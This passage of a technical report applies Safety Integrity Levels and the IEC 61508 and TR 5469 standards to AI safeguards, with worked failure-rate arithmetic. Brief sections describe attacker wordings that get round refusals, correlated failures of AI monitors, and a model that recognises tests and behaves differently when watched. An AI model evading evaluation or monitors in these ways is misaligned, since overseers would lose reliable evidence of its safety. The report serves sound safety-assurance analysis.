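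The remaining risk also depends on how often the device has to act. If the agent in case A caused an overpressure every year instead of every 20 years, a device with a PFD of 0.002 would leave one fatal accident in 5,000 years instead of one in 100,000. The SIL and the "safety" percentage would stay the same.

Khlaaf and Myers West also leave out the hourly scale, which is the relevant one for most AI services. Suppose that a public model receives 1,000 harmful requests an hour and its filter misses one in 1,000. That miss rate corresponds to SIL 2 on the per-demand scale. On the hourly scale, the filter fails once an hour, which would be 100,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1 if every miss counted as dangerous. To get below that limit, it would have to miss fewer than one request in 100 million. Neither problem with the table weakens their political argument that AI companies should not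 set the limits.

### How many demands a test needs

Suppose that a safeguard fails on each demand with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the tester needs n = 3/p demands in a row without a failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood use the same multipliers for all four levels. Here, 95% confidence means only that a safeguard that narrowly misses the target, or is worse, would pass the test at most one time in 20.

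The next table applies this to case A. Its last column shows how long the operators of 1,000 identical plants would wait if they relied on real overpressures, which would occur 50 times a year across all the plants.

| Required PFD | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence | Waiting time across 1,000 plants (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 150 | 230 | 3 years |
| 0.002 | 1,500 | 2,300 | 30 years |
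| 0.0002 | 15,000 | 23,000 | 300 years |

A single plant would need 30,000 years to collect 1,500 demands, so the demands have to be simulated. This is quite feasible: if a simulated overpressure takes one minute, 1,500 take about a day and 15,000 take ten days. A test plan can also allow for one failure, but this raises the number of demands needed to about 4.7/p, or roughly 2,400 for a PFD of 0.002.

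### The limits found in 1993

The testing time needed becomes impractical for software that runs continuously and must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli looked at systems such as flight controls, where the target can be a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Butler and Finelli call software "ultrareliable" if it fails less than 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a range that includes SIL 3 and SIL 4 on the hourly scale.

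Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They considered testing, models of how software improves as people repair it, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining this evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to validate ultra-high dependability.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system has to respond only once a month and a tester can check each response in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure even at the flight-control target. They did not think this would help much, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check whether each answer was right. Still, the shutdown device in case A belongs to this class, and its targets are far less strict than the flight-control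 target.

The scope of the 1993 results is still in dispute. In a mailing-list exchange in February 2025, Ladkin wrote that Littlewood and Strigini had shown that statistical evaluation can't establish SIL 2 to SIL 4 in advance. Jones (2025) challenged that reading of their paper in a reply in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on the mode of operation. At the lenient end of SIL 2, a rarely used function needs only 300 demands, while a continuous function needs three million hours, which is 342 years on one machine or four months on 1,000 machines. For SIL 4, a continuous function would need 34 years even on 1,000 machines.

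*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but Part 7 acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with such techniques.

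### Why the sum fails for AI safeguards

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the 3/p rule holds only if test demands have exactly the same distribution as real ones, testers detect every failure, nothing carries over from one demand to the next, and the probability of failure stays constant. They describe a typical client who has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. The rule requires only 30 million hours, but the result is valid only if the inputs in the new application follow the same distribution as those in the logs. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could show this.

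An AI model can meet some of these conditions, but others are harder to meet. Language models often give different answers to the same question, but this does not in itself invalidate the calculation, as long as the overall chance of failure is constant. An operator can also clear a model's memory after each demand, just as some nuclear protection systems return to their initial state after acting.

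**Adversarial demands.** An attacker looks for the inputs on which a safeguard fails, so real demands do not follow the distribution in the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood give an example from ordinary software. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode they stop performing their safety function. The operating history that a customer receives will usually contain no trace of the problem, because the supplier does not consider that mode relevant to normal operation. A wording that gets round a model's refusals has the same effect. Suppose that a monitor passes 15,000 tests and really does have a PFD of 0.0002 on ordinary demands. If one real demand in 100 comes from an attacker with a wording that always works, the overall PFD is

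0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0102

The monitor drops from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 1 range, although the test result was correct for the demands it covered.

**Correlated failures.** Two weak safeguards can make a strong one if they fail independently. Two AI monitors that each miss one demand in 50 would together miss one in 2,500, which is in the SIL 3 range. Testers could establish each monitor's miss rate with 150 demands. But if the second monitor also misses a quarter of the demands that the first one misses, the pair misses one in 200 and falls to SIL 2. Two models trained on similar data may well miss the same demands.

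Butler and Finelli explain why testers cannot simply verify independence. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. If testers then assumed independence, they would underestimate the failure rate of a system in which three such programs vote on each answer by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers would have to try the two monitors together on 7,500 demands to show that the pair misses only one demand in 2,500.

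**Updates.** A new version of a model is a different system, so the demands that the old version passed no longer count. Software engineers have tried to carry evidence from version to version with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied these models to six programs and found that reaching the flight-control target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Modest targets would take much less, but the method assumes that repairs make a program steadily better, and retraining a neural network to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. In case A the operator can avoid the problem by keeping the same version and repeating the ten days of simulation before every change. Users of a hosted model may be unable to keep the same version.

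**Recognising tests.** If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the tests measure the wrong probability. Suppose an AI monitor recognises every simulated demand and never fails on one, but misses one real demand in 50. It would pass all 15,000 tests, although its real PFD is 0.02. If a model detected tests but behaved the same either way, the results would not be misleading. But testers would have to rule out a difference before using the 3/p rule, and more test cases of the same kind would not help them do so. The problem is smaller for the shutdown device in case A, because engineers can feed it recorded or simulated pressure readings through the same connection that it uses in operation.

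Hidden dependencies can also invalidate a test. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software whose developer was sure that it did not use satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed those signals, the software soon stopped working properly. Such dependencies are likely to be harder to find in a trained model, because nobody wrote its rules down.

A benchmark score should not be read as a safeguard's failure rate. Suppose that a model answers 97% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% when it has to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. It would be wrong to read the first result as SIL 1 and the second as no SIL. The questions were not chosen to match the safeguard's demand profile, the mix of situations it will actually face, such as the overpressures at one plant. The error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the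 model would fail to protect a reactor. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence, since 500 real demands without a failure support a PFD of about 0.006 at best.

A gap between two such scores would still matter for test design. If a model can pass a question and fail a close variant, one success per scenario doesn't show that the model handles that scenario reliably. A tester also can't reword ten scenarios 1,500 times each and count the results as 15,000 independent demands.

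One way to cope with these limits is to rely less on the software. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show the failure rates required for systems such as avionics. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, he also takes into account that other measures prevent many software failures from becoming accidents, and that engineers correct the software once a failure is found. Together these limit the number of accidents expected over the system's life. The approach suits case A, where a relief valve can prevent an accident after a missed shutdown, so that the failure serves as a warning. It suits case B less well, because a user who has obtained dangerous instructions keeps them after the developer repairs the filter.

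### SILs and developers' capability levels

Frontier AI companies have numbered levels of their own. Feakins and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are a potential analogue of SILs. Both schemes tie safeguards to what a model can do. The resemblance to SILs is mostly in the numbering:

| | SIL | Developers' levels |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One safety function | A model and its capabilities |
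| Starting point | The gap between unprotected and tolerable risk | A dangerous capability |
| Higher level | The safeguard must be more reliable | The model needs stronger safeguards because it could do more harm |
| Permitted failure rate | A numerical band | No comparable band |
| Who sets the levels | International standards committees | The company that develops the model |

A capability level is closer to a statement about the hazard than to a SIL, but it could be a useful first step. If a model reaches a level at which it could help someone build a weapon, the developer knows that the model needs a safety function to block such help. A SIL-like requirement would then specify how often that function may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the developers' frameworks for omitting this kind of number. For example, a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" gives no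 probability and does not define the catastrophe.

Feakins and colleagues think industry standards for the hazards behind these levels are worth researching, and they point to the car industry, which has its own integrity levels in ISO 26262. For Anthropic's levels, they cite the company's 2024 policy. A company can revise such a policy whenever it likes, whereas the operator in case A can change its safeguards but not the definition of SIL 2. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and the organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November.

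Without a common standard, each developer also has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. The fragment holds only if all seven of its parts are true. To have 95% confidence in the fragment, the developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be very hard to achieve.

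The same problem affects a successful test. Suppose 1,500 failure-free demands give the operator in case A 95% confidence in a PFD of 0.002. The operator must also believe that the simulator is realistic, that the testers noticed every failure, and that nobody has altered the model since. If the argument has seven such parts and the operator is 95% sure of each, the overall confidence is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. This calculation treats the doubts as independent, as Barrett and colleagues did. They note that an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might justify more confidence.

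### Criticisms of SILs

Even in established industries, some engineers think SILs do more harm than good. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, argued that they harm safety and that engineers should abandon them. Redmill had listed many of the problems three years earlier but wanted to keep the concept.

A SIL sets a target failure rate and also determines how rigorous the development process must be. Following that process increases confidence in the system but usually does not show that it meets the target. Redmill's most important criticism, which draws on Hamilton and Rees, is of the false argument that a system meets SIL 2 because its team followed the process for SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard gives a safety function a reliability target without requiring anyone to show that the software meets its share of that target. They knew of very few cases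 in which anyone had shown this adequately.

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) describes a real project in which a team developed a 200,000-line program using a process that complied with SIL 1. The team found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained on release to operational testing. He calculated from this estimate that, in the worst case, a dangerous failure would occur every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This was better than his worst case, but the run was far too short to show that the program met SIL 1. The system was still acceptable because other measures prevented most dangerous failures from causing harm.

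Bishop's explanation is that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. The same process might leave three faults in 1,000 lines and 3,000 in a million, so no list of techniques can guarantee a failure rate. He proposed a separate index for software, defined by the number of dangerous faults likely to remain. This would be hard to apply to a neural network, because its faults are not individual lines that someone can count. His suggestion to start the lowest band at one failure in 1,000 hours is easier to apply to AI. It would include modest AI safeguards on the scale, with other equipment to back them up.

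Casual use of SILs can also hide the harm that a safeguard does when it acts wrongly. Redmill's example is a fire-control system that releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire. An AI filter that blocks a caller from learning how to stop heavy bleeding would be a similar case, and measuring how often the filter misses harmful requests would not reveal it.

Redmill also sees a conflict between SILs and the ALARP principle. Engineers choose a SIL early, from the risk that seems tolerable at the time. They learn what is reasonably practicable only during design, when they know the options and their costs. Suppose the operator in case A needs a PFD of 0.002, then finds a device with a PFD of 0.0002 for a little more money. The cheaper device would meet the SIL 2 requirement, but British law might well require the better one, so the operator has to treat the SIL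 as a minimum.

Redmill defends SILs as a convenient shorthand that standards already use, and Fowler thinks they help give confidence by matching the rigour of the work to the risk. But Redmill admits that the shorthand is not necessary, because an engineer who has done the analysis properly can state the failure rate directly. For products sold with a SIL label, he wants suppliers to disclose how rigorously they developed the product, who assessed it and how independently, what the tests showed, and how it has performed in use. An AI developer could provide all of this without mentioning a SIL. For the shutdown device in case A, the developer might claim, based on 1,500 simulated demands, that this version of the model fails on fewer than one overpressure in 500 in this plant.

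## The evidence required for software, and what replaces it for trained models

Part 3 of IEC 61508 requires a developer who claims SIL 2 for the program in a shutdown controller to provide evidence of how the team specified, wrote and checked it. The developer rarely has to measure how often the program fails.

Software does not wear out the way hardware does. An engineer with records of 1,000 valves can estimate how often wear makes a valve stick. But if a program misreads a pressure of exactly 10 bar, every copy in every plant misreads it every time. This is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and stops only when somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures behind it.

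A SIL imposes two kinds of requirement, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*. For random hardware failures, the team calculates a failure probability and compares it with the range set for that SIL. For systematic failures, the team follows restrictions on its working methods, tools and quality checks, which should keep such failures negligible.

A systematic failure can still look random from outside, because nobody knows when the input that triggers it, such as a pressure of exactly 10 bar, will occur. This is why Ladkin and Littlewood's demand tests make sense for software. In Part 3 of IEC 61508, however, this "probabilistic testing" is only one of many entries in the tables.

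### The technique tables

Annex A of Part 3 rates each technique for each SIL. The ratings below come from IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, and IEC has since revised some rows. HR means highly recommended, R recommended, NR not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation either way.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured programming | HR | HR | HR | HR |
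| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Revalidating the whole system after a change | – | R | HR | HR |
| Restricting programmers to part of a language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | – | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one rated NR, must record its reasons and agree them with the assessor, so an NR rating is a strong warning but not a ban. Some rows are alternatives, and the team needs only one of them. IEC gives no formula for combining the others, and a note in the draft warns that choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. The tables therefore do not support the false argument that Redmill criticised, in which a team claims SIL 2 because it followed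 the SIL 2 process.

The SIL also affects how convincing the evidence must be. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, quotes an informal scale of rigour from the current edition:

| Rigour | Kind of evidence | Expected for |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective acceptance criteria, as in field trials or tests based on judgement | SIL 1 and 2 |
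| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as measured test coverage | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning, such as formal proof | SIL 4, where available |

On this scale, red teaming of a language model is mostly R1, because the testers decide as they go what to try and what counts as a failure. The 1,500 simulated overpressures that would support a PFD of 0.002 arguably reach R2, because their pass mark is fixed in advance. R3 is much harder to reach, because even a very powerful proof tool needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has written one for "gives no dangerous answer".

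A matching checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) lists 45 targets for the assessor to examine. At every SIL, the software requirements must be precise, unambiguous and traceable to the requirements of the whole system. The team must also be able to rebuild earlier versions and keep master copies for as long as the released software is in use. SIL 3 adds evidence of completeness, for example from an analysis of every state the program can be in. At SIL 4, the team must specify the safety function with a formal method, meaning a mathematical notation. The assessor's required independence also rises, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

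### The entry on artificial intelligence

Only the last row of the first table mentions AI, and people sometimes read too much into it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports the same ratings for the 2010 edition but applies them to "the use of AI" in general.

The entry is narrower than that, because it appears in the table on software architecture alongside error-correcting codes, recovery blocks and retry mechanisms, all of which help a running program cope with faults. It would cover an AI component that repaired the shutdown program's data after an error, but not an AI monitor that decides when to shut down the reactor, the plant agent in case A, or a language model that an engineer uses to write code.

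This does not permit the AI monitor, because it is still software in a safety function and the other rows apply to it. Its developer would struggle to satisfy many of them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, adds that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI and that the fault-correction entry is under review for future editions of Part 3.

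### Why the tables fit trained models badly

Under Part 3, developers start with a written specification and trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to code, then to a test. When a team trains a model, the choice of data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) take the place of the specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace.

TR 5469 illustrates this with a car that must detect all pedestrians. Engineers can write down the goal, but they cannot easily list everyone it covers, such as a person in a wheelchair. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The sensors of an experimental Uber car detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road, but in the five seconds before the collision the system kept changing its classification of her.

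Some tasks allow a tighter specification. Standards for person-detecting sensors can require that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces it. The requirement "close the valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar" is just as easy to trace. But engineers seldom need a trained model for a function they can specify this precisely. They could use a pressure switch to control the valve, for example.

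An inspector can review all of a neural network's code without learning how the network will behave, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Coverage measurements are also uninformative. Part 3 includes tests that run every statement and branch of a program, because an untested branch may hide a fault. A typical deep network has hardly any branches, since it performs the same multiplications on every input. A single picture of an empty road could therefore achieve 100% coverage without showing whether the network recognises a pedestrian.

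Corrections are also hard to isolate. In an ordinary program, a team can usually add a check for one hazard and test that check by itself. If the team retrains a model with added pictures of wheelchairs, the model may also respond differently to cyclists, so the team has to repeat the tests for every other hazard. Even a full inspection of the training data would not establish how the model behaves. Ladkin cites research on networks whose decisions changed when they received the same training data in a different order.

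Finally, a model's answers can become wrong because the world changes. Suppose a model estimates how close a worker can safely stand to a machine, and the factory later runs the machine faster. The same sensor readings still produce the same answer, but that answer is now wrong. TR 5469 calls this concept drift. An ordinary program with a fixed safety distance would also be wrong, but an engineer could find that distance in the code.

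### What the tables still cover

TR 5469 describes a warehouse robot in which only a small part of the system is trained. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, sends a stop signal to the motor. The network and its distance estimates need new methods, but engineers can validate everything else under existing standards.

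Developers can also apply much of Part 3 of IEC 61508 to the software that runs the network, such as the mathematical libraries, the compiler and the machine code. TR 5469 distinguishes between training and use. Developers often train a model with uncertified commercial software, but they can convert it with a certified tool before it runs in the product. They also need to address hardware faults as usual.

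An annex of TR 5469 goes through the Part 3 tables row by row and marks most techniques as applicable to AI. The annex covers only elements that already comply with existing standards, so these positive entries are less reassuring than they look. It describes coding standards and strong typing as very difficult to apply to models themselves. Probabilistic testing is easier to apply, provided that the team defines the target probability and specifies the test set systematically. Rules for changes also apply, and the annex recommends writing a protocol during development for what to do when the model changes.

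### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by its role and by how well engineers know how to assure it. The last column below applies the usage levels to the plant in case A.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, in which the AI can lead to automated decisions | A monitor that closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A model that reports a faulty pressure sensor |
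| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that writes a pressure display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The plant agent |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control | A chatbot on an isolated office network |

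An AI technology's class depends on the methods available to reduce its risk. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear formula with hand-chosen parameters. Class II covers AI that those standards cannot fully handle, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain several classes, for example when Class I libraries run a Class II or III network.

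The two scales combine as follows:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts and an appropriate set of extra requirements | No suitable methods known |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

Only AI at Level D may continue to learn in operation. At the other levels, learning has to end before use.

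The scheme helps engineers see which questions to ask, but it doesn't produce a SIL or a failure rate. For Class II, the table lists an "appropriate set of requirements" at all five levels from A1 to C, and the developer decides what that set contains. TR 5469 is also informative, so nobody can fail to comply with it. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to good professional practice.

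TR 5469 does not set a limit on risk. The acceptance criteria for an AI component have to fit a wider criterion, such as ALARP, which must come from elsewhere. TR 5469 also describes tolerable risk as what people accept "based on the current state of the art", whereas IEC 61508 refers to the values of society. Under TR 5469's wording, many deaths caused by an AI model might count as tolerable because no better model existed, even if society had never agreed to accept them.

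### How a model gets into Class II

To place a model in Class II, the developer divides its creation and use into three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer lists desirable properties, such as robustness to small disturbances, then finds methods that address them and sets acceptance criteria.

TR 5469 applies this to the warehouse robot and to a car's camera system, and places both at Level A1 and in Class II. For the car, one property is "specifiability", which concerns how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The suggested methods include defining the road types and weather that the data must cover. Two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random 10%.

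Such checks are useful, but they do not show that the result is safe enough for a particular SIL. The annex includes the detailed analysis of only one property for each of the two systems. Its criteria for the robot include pixel-level, image-level and sequence-level measures but no value that the network must reach. A developer could follow the method carefully and still not know whether the network misses one person in 100 or one in 10,000.

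The advice on test data is more concrete. Starting from the hazard analysis, testers ask:

1. Does the data include every hazardous scenario that the analysis found?
2. Does it cover all reasonable variations of the situations that lead to each hazard?
3. Is it large and diverse enough for each of those situations?
4. Do the results stay the same when the input varies in ways that should not matter?

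To answer the first question for an AI monitor in case A, the team would simulate data on a closed outlet valve, a failed cooling pump and every other cause of overpressure it had found. To answer the fourth, the team might add a little noise to the pressure reading and check that the monitor still reacts.

TR 5469 suggests including rare but severe events in the data more often than they occur in reality. This is sensible for finding faults, but it breaks the condition that test demands have the same distribution as real ones. Suppose a monitor misses one rare event in 100 and one ordinary event in 10,000. If half of the test cases are rare events, the monitor fails about one test in 200. If only 1% of real demands are rare events, it fails about one real demand in 5,000. Testers have to weight the results by the real frequencies before comparing them with a required PFD.

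### Conventional functions that supervise the AI

TR 5469 favors an architecture that tolerates an AI failure over one that relies only on a better model. It describes several arrangements, which designers can combine.

A monitor can check the AI and, if it detects a problem, hand control to a simpler **back-up function** without AI. The back-up may be an ordinary controller, or it may just switch the power off. Detection is the weak point. The monitor can check for inputs unlike the training data, outputs outside known limits, or signs of uncertainty inside the network. Signs of uncertainty are unreliable because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the monitor is itself an AI model, the designer also has to justify treating it as independent of the first.

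A **safe envelope** lets the AI choose any action within limits that a supervisor enforces. In case A, the supervisor might reject every setpoint above 8 bar. If the limits are too tight, the AI can do little more than follow them, and the plant gains nothing from it. Fixed limits can also be too simple for equipment that responds slowly. Pressure in a hot reactor may keep rising after the heating stops, so the supervisor has to step in while it can still bring the reactor to a safe state. Engineers can use control theory to calculate when it must do so if they have a good model of the reactor.

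When several models vote, differences in their development teams, training data, sensors and hardware make it less likely that they all fail together. This diversity may help little against an attacker, because an input designed to fool one model often fools others with a different structure.

A human supervisor is another possibility, but may add risks. In an example from TR 5469, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver does not see the ice, cannot understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

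The car in the Uber accident had lost a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's classification of the woman. Its manufacturer, Volvo, had installed an automatic braking system, but this was disabled in favour of Uber's own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Ladkin does not say whether Volvo's system would have prevented the death.

### The plant agent in the scheme

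The agent in case A belongs at Level C, since TR 5469's example of that level is AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The fit is imperfect, because a note describes Level C as including AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk, and the agent's failures do matter to that risk. If the shutdown device only just meets the limit of one fatal accident in 10,000 years, an agent that causes twice as many overpressures as expected makes the plant exceed that limit.

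The class is harder to determine because TR 5469 has no worked example with a language model. Unless the operator can identify methods that control how often the agent chooses a dangerous setpoint, the agent is in Class III, for which there is no solution at Level C.

The operator can avoid much of this difficulty by making the conventional safeguard stronger. Assume that the agent causes one overpressure a year, 20 times the original estimate. One in ten would kill somebody, so the shutdown device needs a PFD of

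0.0001 ÷ (1 × 1/10) = 0.001

This is at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The operator can enforce the assumption by disconnecting the agent for the rest of the year after its first overpressure. The plant then meets its limit even if the estimate for the agent was far too optimistic, provided the agent cannot interfere with the shutdown device or its own disconnection. Most of the evidence the operator needs is about sensors, valves and a short program, which Part 3 covers well.

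This solution does not make the agent a Level D system, because the agent still affects the demand rate. Its learning would therefore have to end before use. It is unclear whether notes that the agent saves and later rereads count as learning, but they could change its behaviour without changing any weights.

### Ladkin's objection from adaptive control

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 rests on too narrow a picture of AI. In this picture, a model, which Ladkin calls an oracle, stores knowledge about a subject, and an algorithm queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm contains little information about the application, so engineers can treat it as ordinary software under IEC 61508.

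Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself to changes in the machine it controls. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls near Sioux City, and the crew steered it with the engines. NASA later flew a similar aircraft, an MD-11, by engine thrust alone. In Ladkin's account, the pilots used their normal controls, and a neural network that kept learning in flight translated their inputs into differences in thrust. In the early 2000s NASA used the NF-15B, a modified fighter, to test adaptive control meant to let pilots fly the aircraft normally after it lost some control surfaces.

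In such an aircraft, the neural network is part of the controller rather than a separate model that the controller queries. It contains the knowledge of how to fly and produces commands for the control surfaces and engines rather than predictions, so a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin therefore finds it implausible that engineers could treat the controller as ordinary software, and concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive control.

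Ladkin's objection is stronger against the wording he quotes than against the published text. He quotes a combination of "an algorithm and a model", which probably comes from a draft. The published version refers to an AI model and its parameters, and attributes the difficulty to parameters that come from data. That description fits a neural controller reasonably well, because engineers can check the code that runs the network but can't easily check what its weights will do.

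Part of the objection still applies after the change. The table allows learning in operation only at Level D, and a controller that learns in flight cannot be at Level D because it moves the aircraft. The scheme therefore excludes the system that Ladkin describes and provides no method for making it safe.

Ladkin suggests that assessors ask whether a model is accurate, whether its subject allows definite answers, and whether it can give a chain of reasoning for its decisions. A model that reads medical scans may be accurate even though its subject, "normal" anatomy, is vague. A footnote excludes large language models from the paper, so his argument is not evidence about the plant agent or a public chat service.

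### TS 22440 and its reach

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, and DIN says engineers are to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

The work is well under way but unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, the latest stage recorded for that part. The voting draft of the new IEC 61508 allows Class II software only with extra requirements from TS 22440. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is finished, developers of such software may have to work from drafts.

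Part 2 of TS 22440 is meant to apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, so its scope does not exclude frontier models. The approach is harder to use on them, however, because an operator who rents a frontier model usually cannot inspect its training data, keep a master copy or rebuild an earlier version. An assessor might want evidence of all three. The developer could provide some of this evidence, but would not know the hazards of each plant.

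TR 5469 covers AI in protective functions but not AI used for inherently safe design. Refusal training arguably belongs to design, so TR 5469's methods may not cover the main safeguard of many public models.

In case A these gaps are manageable, because a conventional device can measure the pressure and stop the reactor whatever the agent does. In case B no instrument measures whether a text will help someone cause harm. TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions. A content filter that could judge such text would probably be a trained model itself, at Level A1, and its developer would have to show that it belongs in Class II. The first question about its test data would be whether they include every hazardous scenario from the hazard analysis, but nobody has a complete list of those scenarios for a public model.

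## How established industries calibrated the generic standard

IEC 61508 requires a figure for tolerable risk but does not provide one. Refineries, carmakers and railways, which have used the standard or others derived from it for decades, took their figures from different sources, often outside any standard.

### The order of events

| Year | Document | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1 | Civil aviation |
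| 1996 | ANSI/ISA 84.01 | US process plants |
| 1998 | IEC 61508, first edition | All industries |
| 1999 | EN 50126 | Railways |
| 2003 | IEC 61511 | Process plants |
| 2005 | IEC 62061 | Machinery |
| 2011 | ISO 26262 | Cars |
| 2022 | ISO 21448 | Cars, for harm without a fault |
| 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars, for AI components |

The generic standard appeared before most of its sector versions, but some industries had written standards earlier. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004) write in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* that IEC 61511 differs from IEC 61508 mainly because American process plants already had their own standard.

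Process companies waited five years for their own version of IEC 61508, and carmakers waited thirteen. In the meantime, companies could apply the generic standard directly, but they had to choose their own risk targets, and some did not realise this. Pearce, Catmur and Stevens (2004), in *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508*, report that firms copied the standard's example methods into their written procedures, apparently without choosing any risk criteria.

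IEC 61511 gave process companies better tools for setting integrity levels but did not choose the criteria for them. In Part 3 of the 2016 edition, IEC offers a framework but does not specify the level for any application, and it warns that its descriptions are too brief to implement. Torres-Echeverria (2014) explains in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* that each organisation must set the tolerable risk for its own process or facility.

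### A calibrated risk graph, step by step

A risk graph is a decision tree. The analyst imagines the plant without the safety function in question and answers four questions about a hazardous event. The answers lead to a box that contains a SIL. IEC 61511 includes an example with numerical ranges:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Consequence: how many people would die if the area were occupied? | Minor injury only; 0.01 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1; more than 1 |
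| Occupancy: how often is somebody in the danger zone? | Less than 10% of the time; 10% or more |
| Avoidance: could people escape the harm? | Yes, if three conditions hold; otherwise no |
| Demand rate: how often would the event occur in a year? | Less than 0.1D; 0.1D to D; D to 10D |

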